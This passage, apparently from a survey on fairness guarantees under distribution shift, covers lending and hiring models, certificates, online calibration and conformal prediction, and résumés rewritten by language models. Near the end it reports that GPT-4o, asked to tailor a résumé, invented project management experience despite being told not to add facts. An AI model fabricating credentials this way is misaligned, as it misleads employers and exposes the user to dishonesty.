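Without a fairness rule, the bank would lend to 36% of the advantaged group. Demographic parity requires it to lend to the same share of each group, and the larger group has more influence on which share is most profitable. When the disadvantaged group is small, the bank chooses a share close to 36% and gives that group far more loans than it can repay. The rule is meant to protect the disadvantaged group but harms it most when it is a small minority.

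Liu and colleagues found the same effect in the American credit scores that Hardt, Price and Srebro had analyzed. Black borrowers made up 18% of the population and white borrowers the rest. When a default cost the bank four times what a good loan earned, demographic parity lowered black borrowers' average score. When a default cost ten times as much as a good loan earned, the bank lent less to everyone and demographic parity did not lower that average. Equal opportunity did not lower it in either case.

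Equal opportunity isn't always the safer rule. Liu and colleagues show that in some populations it causes harm while demographic parity brings improvement. Equal opportunity can even make the bank lend less to the disadvantaged group than it would with no fairness rule. The results also depend on how accurately the bank measures creditworthiness. If the bank underestimates the disadvantaged group's creditworthiness, it lends to too few of the group's members, and a fairness rule is more likely to help.

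These results come from a simple model that assumes a rejection doesn't change an applicant's score. In reality, a denied application can lower the score slightly, and missing out on a loan may harm the applicant in ways a credit score doesn't measure.

A bank that can predict how loans affect credit scores can set its lending rule to improve them. Liu and colleagues suggest maximizing the disadvantaged group's average score subject to a limit on lost profit. The bank then lends at the rate that is best for the group, or as close to it as the limit allows. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) introduces ELF, a training method that uses a measure of how an earlier model's decisions affected each person and requires the new model's delayed impact to stay within stated limits. ELF can also impose common static fairness definitions. Both approaches depend on how well past effects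 predict future ones. The score changes of people who received loans under an earlier, stricter rule may be a poor guide to how loans would affect the people whom a more generous rule would add.

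## How far a guarantee carries over when the population shifts

A lender that cannot forecast how people will respond may still be able to say how much the population could change at most. Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022) turn such a limit into a fairness guarantee in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*. They ask how large the fairness gap could become in the worst population within the limit. They do not assume a particular cause for the change, which could be strategic applicants, a recession or the use of the model in a new place.

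Suppose the lender trains a classifier $h$ on a source population $\mathcal S$ and uses it on a target population $\mathcal T$. For each group $g$, $B_g$ is the most that the group's distribution can change, on some scale, and $L_g$ is the most that the gap can grow per unit of change. Then

$$\Delta(h;\mathcal T) \le \Delta(h;\mathcal S) + \sum_g L_g B_g.$$

A static guarantee bounds the first term on the right, and the second term accounts for the shift. The sensitivity $L_g$ depends on the fairness definition and on how the population changes.

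### Two kinds of shift

Covariate shift changes how common each combination of features is within a group, but people with the same features repay as often as before:

$$\Pr_{\mathcal T}[Y \mid X, A] = \Pr_{\mathcal S}[Y \mid X, A].$$

Label shift changes the share of a group that is qualified, but qualified people look the same as before, and so do unqualified people:

$$\Pr_{\mathcal T}[X \mid Y, A] = \Pr_{\mathcal S}[X \mid Y, A].$$

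Applicants who pay down their debts cause a covariate shift if they become as likely to repay as people who already had little debt. A recession causes a label shift if the new defaulters have the same mix of features as the old ones. Gaming fits neither definition, because a given score no longer implies the same chance of repayment and defaulters' features look better than before.

### Label shift and the price of accuracy

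Let $q_g$ be the qualified share of group $g$. The true positive rate $\mathrm{TPR}_g$ is the share of its qualified members whom the lender accepts, and the false positive rate $\mathrm{FPR}_g$ is the same share among its unqualified members. The group's acceptance rate is

$$a_g = q_g\,\mathrm{TPR}_g + (1-q_g)\,\mathrm{FPR}_g.$$

Under label shift, the two rates stay the same because the features of qualified and unqualified people do. Equalized odds and equal opportunity therefore carry over exactly. Demographic parity doesn't. If $q_g$ changes by at most $B_g$, the acceptance rate changes by at most $B_g$ times the slope of this line, so for two groups

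$$\Delta_{DP}(h;\mathcal T) \le \Delta_{DP}(h;\mathcal S) + \sum_g \big|\mathrm{TPR}_g-\mathrm{FPR}_g\big|\,B_g.$$

Suppose a lender accepts 90% of qualified applicants and 10% of unqualified applicants in both groups. If half of each group is qualified, the lender accepts half of each group. If the qualified share of one group rises to 60%, the lender accepts 58% of that group, and the gap grows from 0 to 0.08, the most the bound allows. If the other group's qualified share also falls to 40%, the gap is 0.16, which is again the most the bound allows. But if both shares rise to 60%, parity still holds, while the bound still allows a gap of 0.16 because it depends only on the size of the changes and not their direction.

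For more than two groups, Chen and colleagues add up the gaps between all pairs of groups and multiply each sensitivity by the number of groups minus one. Their printed definition counts each pair twice, but their bounds are for a sum that counts each pair once.

The difference $\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}$ also measures how well a classifier separates qualified from unqualified people, so more accurate classifiers have weaker guarantees of demographic parity. A lender that flips a coin has a difference of 0, so label shift cannot disturb its parity. With a TPR of 0.6 and an FPR of 0.4, a lender classifies 60% of people correctly, and a change of 0.1 in one group's qualified share adds at most 0.02 to the parity gap. With rates of 0.9 and 0.1, it classifies 90% correctly, but the same change can add 0.08. A perfect classifier accepts exactly the qualified people, so a group's acceptance rate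 must change whenever its qualified share does. A lender that aims for equalized odds does not face this trade-off.

*Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026) shows that, under the same kind of shift, a classifier that is better than chance in both groups can satisfy parity before and after the shift only if the changes in the groups' qualified shares have one particular ratio. When both groups have the same sensitivity, both shares must change by the same amount. The share of accepted applicants who repay can also diverge between the groups. In the example, it starts at 90% in both. After the qualified share rises to 60% in the first group and falls to 40% in the second, the share of accepted applicants who repay is 93% in the first and 86% in the second.

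Asiaee and Aryan correct for the shift by estimating each group's new qualified share from applications alone, before anyone has repaid or defaulted. If a group's acceptance rate has risen from 50% to 58% and the true and false positive rates are still 0.9 and 0.1, the qualified share must now be 60%. The lender can then reset each group's threshold. On US income data that they resampled to create a label shift, an unadjusted classifier had a parity gap of 0.189 between women and men and an accuracy of 84.6%. The correction reduced the gap to 0.013 and accuracy to 82.1%.

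The estimate goes wrong if applicants game the rule. An acceptance rate of 58% could also mean that more unqualified people have learned to pass, and the lender would then believe a group had improved when it had not.

### Covariate shift

To measure a covariate shift, compare how common each combination of features is before and after it:

$$\omega_g(x) = \frac{\Pr_{\mathcal T}[X=x \mid A=g]}{\Pr_{\mathcal S}[X=x \mid A=g]}.$$

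A weight of 2 means that such applicants have become twice as common. The weights average 1 over the group's source population, so its acceptance rate changes by

$$\mathbb E_{\mathcal S}\big[h(X)\,(\omega_g(X)-1)\big] = \mathrm{Cov}_{\mathcal S}\big(h(X),\,\omega_g(X)\big).$$

A covariance is never larger than the product of the two standard deviations, and a yes-or-no decision with acceptance rate $a_g$ has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{a_g(1-a_g)}$. Therefore

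$$\Delta_{DP}(h;\mathcal T) \le \Delta_{DP}(h;\mathcal S) + \sum_g \sqrt{a_g(1-a_g)\,\mathrm{Var}_{\mathcal S}(\omega_g)}.$$

The sensitivity is highest when the lender accepts half of a group. This bound on demographic parity also holds when applicants game the rule, because the derivation does not use the outcome $Y$.

Equal opportunity depends on $Y$, and a covariate shift can break it. Suppose half of a group's applicants have a 60% chance of repaying, half have a 90% chance, and the lender accepts only the safer half. The lender then accepts 60% of the people who would repay. If the safer applicants grow to 70% of the group, it accepts 78% of the people who would repay. Chen and colleagues bound the resulting gap between groups by finding the lowest and highest true positive rate that each group could reach.

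The parity bound has been applied to a model of strategic response. Scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and people who fall short of the threshold $\tau$ by less than their budget $m$ try to raise their scores. Someone who is $d$ short succeeds with probability $1-d/m$, and then lands at a random point between the threshold and the highest score their budget allows. With a threshold of 0.5 and a budget of 0.3, 15% of the group moves from rejection to acceptance. If the other group has no budget, a gap of 0.15 opens between the two groups' acceptance rates.

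The weights in this model have a variance of $2m/3$, which is 0.2 here, so the bound allows a gap of $\sqrt{0.25\times0.2}=0.224$. Chen and colleagues' printed formula for this model omits the square root. It gives each group a term of $\tau(1-\tau)\cdot\tfrac23 m$, or 0.05 here, which is a third of the gap the model produces. *Model Transferability with Responsive Decision Subjects* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2021), which studies accuracy under the same response model, includes the square root.

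The bound is higher than the actual gap because it covers the worst shift with the same variance. In that shift, every rejected score becomes 45% rarer and every accepted score 45% more common, whereas the people who respond strategically have scores just below the threshold. The bound is even looser for small budgets. A budget of 0.03 produces a gap of 0.015, but the bound allows 0.071.

This result depends on the random landing point. In the standard model, applicants raise their scores exactly to the threshold. If scores come in steps of 0.01 and everyone within 0.3 of the threshold does this, applicants at the threshold of 0.5 become 31 times as common. The variance of the weights is then 9.3, and the bound allows a gap of 1.5, although no gap can be larger than 1.

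### The census test

Chen and colleagues tested their bounds on 1,599,229 records from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey. They prepared the data with a software package that Ding, Hardt and colleagues introduced in *Retiring Adult* (2021) for studying how populations differ between states and years. The classifiers predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, with women and men as the groups and a range of thresholds for each group. In one test, Chen and colleagues trained classifiers on one state and used them in another. In the other, they trained classifiers on a state's 2014 data and used them on its 2018 data.

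A statistical test suggested that some features, such as race and working hours, differed between states far more than income did. Between years, income changed more than the features. The paper therefore applied the covariate-shift bounds across states and the label-shift bound over time. Over time, the parity bound exceeded the real change but was of the same order of magnitude. Across states, the equal-opportunity bound also exceeded the real change and was tightest for accurate classifiers, while the parity bound was useful only for some thresholds.

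Differences between real populations rarely involve only one kind of shift. *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) points out that New York and South Dakota differ in both the features and their relationship to income. *Augmented Inverse Hybrid Weighting* (2026), which also compares states using this survey, acknowledges that it is unclear in advance which model of the shift will fit. Chen and colleagues note that their bounds for the two kinds of shift cannot be combined without more information about the populations in between.

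The census test also provides little evidence about adaptation, since nobody in the survey was responding to these classifiers. And the shifts it used had already happened, whereas a lender in 2014 would have needed a limit on how much the population could change by 2018.

### Limits on how far people move

A certificate can instead limit how far people's features move. Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *From Fragile to Certified*, use the Wasserstein distance, the least movement needed to turn one population into another. They calculate the largest fairness gap in any population within a distance $\delta$ of the observed one, assuming nobody's group or true outcome changes. Gaming meets this assumption because it changes only the features.

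The strictest version of this distance requires that no individual move by more than $\delta$. In the worst case, everyone in one group who was less than $\delta$ short of the acceptance threshold is accepted, and everyone in the other group who cleared it by less than $\delta$ is rejected. This version suits manipulation budgets because, if no applicant can change their features by more than $\delta$, the certificate covers every possible response. The lender needs to know the budget but not how applicants will use it.

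In the earlier example of a fairness reversal, the accurate rule had a threshold of 0.6 and the fair rule 0.8, and everyone could raise their score by 0.3. The certified gaps follow from the worst case just described.

| Rule | Gap before anyone responds | Certified gap | Actual gap afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 0.48 | 0.90 | 0.42 |
| Fair | 0.32 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The fair rule ends up with the larger gap, although its certified gap is lower. Both certificates are correct, but they bound the worst case, in which only the advantaged group raises its scores and the other group's scores fall. In reality, both groups raise their scores. A lender therefore can't rule out a fairness reversal by choosing the rule with the lower certified gap.

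Other versions limit only the average movement. This gives weaker protection when one group is small, because moving most of that group's borderline applicants adds little to the overall average. Suppose scores are evenly spread in both groups, the threshold is 0.5, and people move by 0.005 on average. The gap can grow by 0.20 if the groups are the same size, but by 0.33 if one group makes up only a tenth of the population.

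An auditor who has only a sample must also enlarge $\delta$ to allow for sampling error, by an amount that shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$. According to *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026), an allowance fixed in advance is safe but can be too pessimistic when there are many features. Ehyaei and colleagues drew 10,000 samples of 1,000 home-equity credit applications each and trained a classifier on every sample. The certified gap for $\delta=0.01$ was usually higher than the gap in the full data set. This experiment tested protection against sampling error and did not include applicants who adapt.

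### When the rule determines the size of the shift

For all these certificates, the lender needs a limit on the population shift before deploying the rule. But past data only show how people responded to earlier rules, and a new rule may provoke a larger response. Chen, Tang and colleagues acknowledge that a lender generally can't calculate how a rule will change the population without deploying it. They suggest assuming a model of how people respond, or taking the worst case over several candidate populations. Both options require the kind of forecast that a simple limit was supposed to replace.

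This dependence can even reverse the trade-off between accuracy and the transfer of parity. Chen, Tang and colleagues use a model from evolutionary game theory in which people copy whatever the rule rewards. A group's next qualified share is its current share multiplied by the true positive rate and divided by the rule's overall accuracy. Suppose half of a group is qualified:

- With true and false positive rates of 0.9 and 0.1, the qualified share stays at 50%, and so does the acceptance rate.
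- With rates of 0.6 and 0.1, the rule is right only 75% of the time. The qualified share falls to 40% and the acceptance rate from 35% to 30%.

The second rule has a sensitivity of 0.5, compared with 0.8 for the first, so it would be safer if the shift were the same under both. But it rejects so many qualified people that fewer become qualified, and this shift opens a gap of 0.05 if the other group does not change.

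A limit on the sensitivity of the distribution map would limit how far the population shifts for a given change in the model. *Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation* (Wang, Wang and Johansson, 2026) combines such a limit with a radius around the population each deployed model produces, and this radius can differ between models. It proves that repeated retraining settles on a model that is the best response to the worst population within its radius. But the user still has to specify how the radius depends on the model, and the result concerns average loss, not the gap between groups.

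A lender could also decline to deploy a rule that it cannot certify. *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* (2022) describes a method by Giguere and colleagues for cases where the population's demographic make-up changes. The user enters each group's share of the new population, either exactly or as a range, and the method tests on held-out data whether the classifier would still be fair. If the method can't show this with high confidence, it returns no model.

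If there is no credible limit on how far the population will shift, the lender can use the bound to decide when to test again. Suppose a rule approves 90% of qualified applicants and 10% of unqualified ones, starts at exact parity, and may have a gap of at most 0.05. Under label shift, the gap stays within 0.05 as long as the changes in the two groups' qualified shares add up to no more than 6.25 percentage points. The lender can calculate this figure before deployment and later use new applications to estimate whether the population has reached it, provided that applicants are not gaming the rule.

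## Guarantees that hold for any sequence of data

Certificates for bounded shifts require a limit on how far the population can move. A lender that learns each borrower's outcome doesn't need this limit, because it can correct its forecasts as outcomes arrive. Researchers prove guarantees for such methods by imagining an opponent who knows the method and everything that has happened so far, and picks each new applicant to make the lender's record as bad as possible. A guarantee that holds against this opponent also holds when applicants game the rule or the economy changes.

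Most of these guarantees bound the average error over the cases the lender has already decided, whereas a static guarantee concerns future applicants.

### Calibration against an opponent

Suppose the lender announces each applicant's probability of repayment. If the opponent can predict the forecast, calibration is impossible, because the opponent can make the applicant repay whenever the forecast is below 0.5 and default otherwise. Every forecast is then off by at least 0.5.

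Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that a lender can avoid this by randomizing. The opponent may know how likely the lender is to announce each number, but must fix the applicant's chance of repayment before the lender draws a number. One proof uses the minimax theorem, which implies that in a two-player zero-sum game where both players can randomize, it doesn't matter who commits first. If the opponent committed first, the lender could announce the true chance of repayment. So the lender must have a randomized strategy that does about as well when it commits first.

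*Online Multivalid Learning* (Gupta, Jung and colleagues, 2021) turns a proof of this kind into an algorithm. The lender divides the forecasts into ranges, such as 0.4 to 0.5, and keeps a running total of outcomes minus forecasts for each range. A positive total means that forecasts in that range have been too low on average.

- If every total is positive, the lender announces 1. No outcome can exceed 1, so the total cannot grow.
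- If every total is negative, the lender announces 0.
- Otherwise, two neighboring ranges have totals of opposite sign (or one of the totals is zero), and the lender picks at random between two numbers on either side of their boundary.

Suppose forecasts just below 0.5 have been too low and forecasts just above it too high, by the same total. The lender tosses a fair coin to choose 0.499 or 0.5 as the next forecast. If the applicant repays, a forecast of 0.499 increases the lower range's error by about a half, while a forecast of 0.5 reduces the upper range's error by about a half. A default has the opposite effects. The expected change in the combined error is therefore about zero, whichever outcome the opponent chose.

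### Calibration in every group

Multicalibration requires the same thing within every group in a collection, and the groups may overlap. The lender now keeps a total $V_{G,i}$ for each group $G$ and range $i$. When an applicant with features $x$ arrives, it combines the totals of all the groups that the applicant belongs to:

$$C_i(x) = \sum_{G \ni x}\big(e^{\eta V_{G,i}} - e^{-\eta V_{G,i}}\big),$$

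where $\eta$ is a small constant. It then follows the same three rules, using $C_i(x)$ in place of the single total. The exponentials give most weight to the groups with the largest errors.

After $T$ applicants, let $N_{G,i}$ be the number from group $G$ whose forecast fell in range $i$. Among them, the average outcome and the average forecast differ by at most $\epsilon\,T/N_{G,i}$. With $K$ groups and $m$ ranges, the expected value of $\epsilon$ is at most about

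$$2\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2Km)}{T}}.$$

For 20 groups, 10 ranges and a million applicants, this is 0.007. Raising the number of groups to 2,000 increases it only to 0.009. But the factor $T/N_{G,i}$ makes the guarantee weak for small groups. If 10% of the applicants are in both the group and the range, their forecasts could be off by 0.07, and if only 1% are, by 0.69.

Calibration is also only one kind of fairness. The theorem does not limit the gap between the groups' acceptance rates, for instance. And because the lender randomizes, two identical applicants can receive slightly different forecasts, so one is accepted and the other rejected if the lender's cutoff lies between the two forecasts.

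### Conformal prediction

A lender may need a likely range for the amount a borrower will repay in the first year. Conformal prediction builds such ranges from any model's past errors. The lender tests the model on 99 borrowers it did not use for training and finds the 90th smallest error, say \$400. The range for the next borrower is the model's prediction plus or minus \$400. If all 100 borrowers are exchangeable, meaning that every order of their data is equally likely, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The range therefore contains the true amount 90% of the time.

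Exchangeability fails when borrowers respond to the model. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, keep the recipe but adjust the miss rate that the lender aims for. Let $\alpha$ be the target miss rate, $\alpha_t$ the rate the lender uses to build the range for borrower $t$, and $\mathrm{err}_t$ equal to 1 if that range misses and 0 otherwise. After each outcome, the lender sets

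$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \mathrm{err}_t).$$

With a target miss rate of 0.1 and a step size $\gamma$ of 0.05, a miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.045, which widens the next range. A hit raises it by 0.005, so nine hits offset one miss.

The proof needs only addition. Summing the updates over $T$ borrowers gives

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T \mathrm{err}_t - \alpha = \frac{\alpha_1-\alpha_{T+1}}{T\gamma}.$$

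When $\alpha_t$ is below 0, the lender announces a range that contains every possible amount. It cannot miss, so $\alpha_t$ goes up. When $\alpha_t$ is above 1, the range is empty and always misses, so $\alpha_t$ goes down. It can therefore never leave the interval from $-\gamma$ to $1+\gamma$, and the average miss rate $\bar e$ satisfies

$$|\bar e-\alpha| \le \frac1T\Big(1+\frac{\max(\alpha_1,1-\alpha_1)}{\gamma}\Big).$$

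With $\gamma=0.05$, a starting value of 0.1 and 1,000 borrowers, the bound is $(1+18)/1000=0.019$, so the lender misses between 8.1% and 11.9% of the time. This argument makes no assumption about where outcomes come from, so it holds even if borrowers see the range and respond to it.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the volatility of 12 stocks. With a fixed $\alpha_t$, the volatility of the mortgage company Fannie Mae fell outside the predicted ranges far too often during the 2008 financial crisis. With the adaptive update, the miss rate over any two-year window differed from 10% by about as much as would be expected from chance alone.

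### Bad periods and unlucky groups

The bound applies to an average over time, so misses can cluster. Starting from $\alpha_1=0.1$ with a step size of $\gamma=0.05$, a lender can miss three borrowers in a row before its range expands to include every possible value. Gibbs and Candès used a step size of 0.005, which makes the ranges steadier but allows 23 misses in a row from the same start. At that step size, the lender would also need about 9,500 borrowers to bring the bound down to 0.019.

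The average miss rate can also be correct when the ranges are useless. A lender that announced a range covering every possible amount nine times out of ten, and an empty range the tenth time, would miss exactly 10% of the time. Gupta and colleagues rule this out with a stricter property called multivalidity, which requires the correct miss rate in every group, even among people who received about the same range.

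Without a requirement for each group, all the misses can fall on one group. If a group makes up a tenth of borrowers, the lender can meet its 10% target while missing every member of that group and no one else.

The simplest remedy is to keep a separate $\alpha_t$ for each group and update it whenever a member's outcome arrives. The lender must then know each borrower's group, and each group's bound depends on its own number of borrowers. The bound is still 0.019 for a group with 1,000 borrowers, but it is 0.38 for a group with 50, which allows a miss rate of up to 48%.

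Overlapping groups cause another problem. A 25-year-old woman would receive one range as a woman and another as a person under 30, and the two might not overlap. Announcing both together is safe, but the result can stay too wide no matter how much data the lender collects. Gupta and colleagues instead compute a single range that works for all the groups by solving a linear program for each new person.

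Groups with equal miss rates can still be treated differently. If the model predicts one group less accurately, that group gets wider ranges. A lender that rejects everyone whose range includes a large loss may then reject more of that group.

### When the forecast changes the outcome

In Gupta and colleagues' calibration game, the opponent fixes the chance of repayment before the lender draws its forecast. But real borrowers may respond to the forecast drawn, for instance because it sets their interest rate. Economists discussed this problem long before machine learning, as Perdomo (2025) recounts in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*. Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because a public forecast can defeat itself. In 1954, Herbert Simon, and also Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, proved that forecasts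 can influence outcomes and still be calibrated, but they did not show how to find such forecasts efficiently.

Perdomo shows how to do so when forecasts affect people's outcomes but not their features. The lender runs an online algorithm that works even if the opponent sees each forecast before choosing the outcome. After $n$ applicants, the algorithm has produced $n$ forecasting rules, and the lender picks one of them at random for each later applicant. An analyst checks the result with $k$ tests, each of which looks for errors in some group or around some forecast. For one such algorithm, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every test finds an average error of at most

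$$\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\Big(\sqrt k+4\sqrt{\ln(k/\delta)}\Big).$$

With 20 tests and a million applicants, this is 0.014 at 95% confidence. Unlike the convergence theorem for retraining, this result does not require people to respond gradually, so it still holds if, for example, a school gives extra help to every pupil whose forecast falls below a cutoff.

However, the tests must treat nearby forecasts almost alike. In an extreme version of one of Perdomo's examples, people repay if the lender announces 0.5 or less and default if it announces more. If the lender announces 0.500 half the time and 0.501 the other half, everyone told 0.500 repays and everyone told 0.501 defaults. The lender still comes very close to passing every such test, because half of its borrowers repay overall.

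Perdomo also proves that, when outcomes are yes or no, forecasts that pass a suitable set of tests are performatively stable, but they can still be as inaccurate as possible. For example, suppose the chance of repayment is 0.01 above the forecast when the forecast is 0.5 or less, and 0.01 below it otherwise. Mixing forecasts of 0.5 and a number just above it passes the tests with a mean squared error of about 0.25. Forecasting 0 for everyone would reduce the error to 0.01, because only 1% would then repay.

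In *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022), Kim and Perdomo instead aim for optimal decisions. They model how each person's outcome depends on that person's features and the decision, then use the model to choose good decisions for many objectives. Their framework does not cover strategic classification.

### Forecasts that create a disparity

Suppose two groups are identical, and each borrower repays with exactly the probability that the lender announces. If the lender announces 0.2 for everyone in one group and 0.8 for everyone in the other, 20% of the first group and 80% of the second repay, and only the forecasts cause the difference. Yet the forecasts are calibrated in both groups, and in every subgroup, for as long as the lender keeps announcing them. An online algorithm learns only from its errors, and these forecasts have no systematic errors to correct.

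The disparity can last even when outcomes follow forecasts less closely. Suppose the lender gives good terms to applicants with a forecast of at least 0.5, and they then repay 80% of the time. Everyone else gets harsh terms and repays 20% of the time. Forecasts of 0.2 and 0.8 are then both calibrated for the same person.

A weak and gradual response does not have this effect. If a forecast of $p$ leads to a repayment rate of $0.25+0.5p$, the only calibrated forecast is 0.5. A lender that started with forecasts of 0.2 and 0.8 would observe repayment rates of 35% and 65% and have to correct both forecasts.

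Pursuing accuracy does not remove the disparity either. When outcomes follow forecasts exactly, a forecast of $p$ has a mean squared error of $p(1-p)$, which is 0.16 for forecasts of 0.2 and 0.8, 0.25 for 0.5, and zero for 0 and 1. The lender could therefore reach perfect accuracy by announcing 0 for one group and 1 for the other. Perdomo points out that a designer can instead choose an objective that rewards good outcomes. A lender that wanted as many people as possible to repay would announce 1 for everyone, and the disparity would disappear. But the lender could not learn from its calibration record that this would work. It would have to experiment, for example by offering some members of the first group the second group's terms.

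### Conformal ranges after retraining

Nearly self-fulfilling forecasts also limit conformal prediction. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) studies prediction ranges that must have the right miss rate in the population a performatively stable model produces. The paper defines the population's sensitivity $L$ so that if two models are a distance $d$ apart, the probability of any event differs by at most $Ld$ between the populations the models produce.

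They prove that if $L$ is 1 or more, no method can guarantee the target miss rate in every such setting unless it sometimes announces every possible outcome. The proof compares a world where the chance of repayment is slightly above the forecast with one where it is slightly below. Repeated retraining would push the forecast close to 1 in the first world and close to 0 in the second. If the difference is small compared with $1/n$, a lender with $n$ observations cannot tell which world it is in. It needs to predict repayment in the first and default in the second, so the only safe option in both is to announce that either could happen.

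If $L$ is below 1, a guarantee is possible but requires more data. A small error in estimating how people behave grows by a factor of $1/(1-L)$ at the stable model, so the lender needs about $1/(1-L)^2$ times as many observations, which is 4 times as many when $L=0.5$ and 100 times as many when $L=0.9$. In the lending example, $L$ is the highest density of applicants' scores multiplied by the effect of a loan on the chance of repayment. If a loan changes that chance by 20 percentage points and the density is at most 2, $L$ is at most 0.4 and the lender needs at most about 2.8 times as much data.

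The lender first retrains until the model is nearly stable, then calibrates its ranges on fresh data from the population that this model produces. If the model is within distance $\epsilon$ of the stable one, the miss rate at the stable model is at most $\alpha+L\epsilon$. In a test on real credit records with simulated manipulation, ranges calibrated on old data contained the true outcome much less than 90% of the time. The new procedure stayed close to 90% by using wider ranges.

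The theory is harder to apply to gaming than Mahrous and Di Pietro suggest. They estimate $L$ from how far applicants change their features, but their measure of distance between populations depends on how many people move. If everyone with a credit score of 600 moves to 601, and nobody had a score of 601 before, the populations before and after the move are as far apart as if those people had moved to 700.

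### Systems that choose their own data

A lender's decisions also determine which outcomes it will see. The resulting shift in the data is easier to handle than the shift caused by applicants' responses, because the lender knows how likely it was to make each choice. Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, prove that a conformal guarantee exists even when each case depends on all the earlier ones. To obtain it, the lender would weight every order in which the data could have arrived by its probability, which is impractical in general because even 20 cases have more than $10^{18}$ possible orders.

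The practical version of the method assumes that people with the same features always have the same chance of each outcome. The weights then depend only on the system's own choices, and the method approximates them from the last few choices. In simulations where a model picked its own training examples, the method kept its target miss rate over 70 choices, while ordinary and adaptive conformal prediction missed too often. The adaptive method's result is consistent with its theorem, because the bound is still 0.27 after 70 rounds with a step size of 0.05 and a starting value of 0.1.

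Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, use similar weights to decide how far a system may depart from a policy that is known to be safe. Let $\pi_0(a\mid x)$ be the probability that the safe policy takes action $a$ for a person with features $x$, and let $\pi(a\mid x)$ be the same for the new policy. The system uses

$$\pi^{(\beta)}(a\mid x)\propto\min\big(\pi(a\mid x),\,\beta\,\pi_0(a\mid x)\big).$$

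Suppose the old rule approved 10% of a certain kind of applicant and the new one would approve 60%. With $\beta=2$, the formula caps approval at 0.2 and leaves rejection at 0.4. Rescaling these to sum to 1 gives an approval rate of one third. The lender starts with a small $\beta$ and raises it as long as the estimated rate of harm, plus a margin for uncertainty, stays within the limit.

The theorem bounds the expected harm by that limit plus a term that depends on how much a single observation can change the chosen $\beta$. In a test on designing synthetic sequences, the uncontrolled system soon produced infeasible designs more than 80% of the time. The method kept this rate under control, and moderate limits also improved the best designs, probably because the system wasted fewer attempts.

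These guarantees do not cover applicants who game the rule or whose outcomes depend on earlier decisions. The limit on harm is an average over everyone, so it does not protect each group separately. The old policy must also have had some chance of taking every action. For example, a lender that has always rejected everyone below a cutoff has no data on what happens when it approves them.

### Outcomes that the lender never sees

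Online calibration and the adaptive update both need the true outcome after every decision, but a lender sees repayments only from people it approves. As *Efficient Online Conformal Selection with Limited Feedback* (2026) explains, the adaptive guarantee relies on $\alpha_t$ keeping an exact running sum of past deviations from the target. If the lender skips rejected applicants, the sum covers only the approved ones. Suppose it approves 600 of 1,000 applicants, and its ranges miss the true outcome for 10% of them. If its ranges would have missed for half of the other 400, the overall miss rate is 26%, but the lender's records show 10%.

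The lender could approve a random 5% of the applicants it would otherwise reject and count each of their outcomes 20 times. But with a step size of 0.05, a single miss among them would lower $\alpha_t$ by about 1, almost its whole range. A smaller step would avoid this but take longer to correct errors. The guarantee would also apply to an estimate of the miss rate instead of the miss rate itself, and the lender would have to make loans it expects to lose money on.

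Even approved applicants' outcomes arrive late. If loans run for a year and 1,000 people apply in that time, the lender decides all 1,000 cases before it can make its first correction, and the bound of 0.019 does not apply to them.

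## Applicants who use language models

Job applicants who ask a language model to improve their résumés don't fit the standard model of strategic classification, in which people know the rule and decide whether responding to it is worth the effort or expense. A rewrite takes almost no effort or money, so people request one without knowing whether it will get them an interview, and they rarely know how the employer scores résumés. The result is partly random, because the same request can produce a different text each time. Some language models also write better résumés than others, which gives an advantage to people with better tools, much as people who could respond more easily had an advantage in earlier models of strategic classification.

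If changes were free in the standard model, everyone would reach the threshold and every gap would close. This doesn't happen with résumés, because an honest rewrite improves the wording but doesn't change the applicant's experience. Cohen, Hsieh and colleagues (2025) build a hiring model around this difference in *Two Tickets are Better than One*. They cite a survey in which 57% of respondents had used AI to create a résumé.

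### What a rewrite does to a score

Cohen and colleagues first collected 50 résumés from people in the occupation that an employer was hiring for, whom they counted as qualified, and 50 from people in a different occupation, whom they counted as unqualified. They asked several language models released in 2023 and 2024 to improve each résumé, then scored the results with Resume Matcher, an open-source program that compares the words in a résumé with those in a job description.

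For a product manager job, the strongest models they tried (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3) raised the scores of unqualified applicants' résumés to about the level of qualified applicants' original résumés. For a design job, these models mainly raised the scores of qualified applicants. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Mixtral 8x7B, which were cheaper or free, did not raise the average score significantly. The better models added a summary and arranged the text like a conventional résumé, while the weaker ones mostly reordered the existing text.

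In a larger set of 520 résumés, rewriting with GPT-4o raised the scores of 75%, while rewriting with Mixtral raised the scores of only half. A second rewrite by the same model changed little.

The researchers had told the models not to add facts. When they instead asked GPT-4o to tailor a game artist's résumé to a project management job, it invented project management experience.

### From unequal tools to unequal hiring

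The model in the paper separates style features, such as vocabulary and grammar, from fundamental features, such as skills and years of experience. A language model replaces the style features with a random draw that does not depend on how the original was written, and it keeps the fundamental features. (The preprint's formal definition accidentally swaps the two, but its explanation and proofs use them this way.)

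Two groups of applicants are identical except that one has a better tool: their original résumés have the same distribution, and people with the same résumé are equally likely to be qualified. The employer has a fixed scoring program and accepts everyone who scores at least $\tau$. Each applicant gets one free rewrite and submits whichever version scores higher. Applicants therefore don't need to know the threshold, but they do need to recognize which version would score higher, which Cohen and colleagues argue is usually easy to do by reading both.

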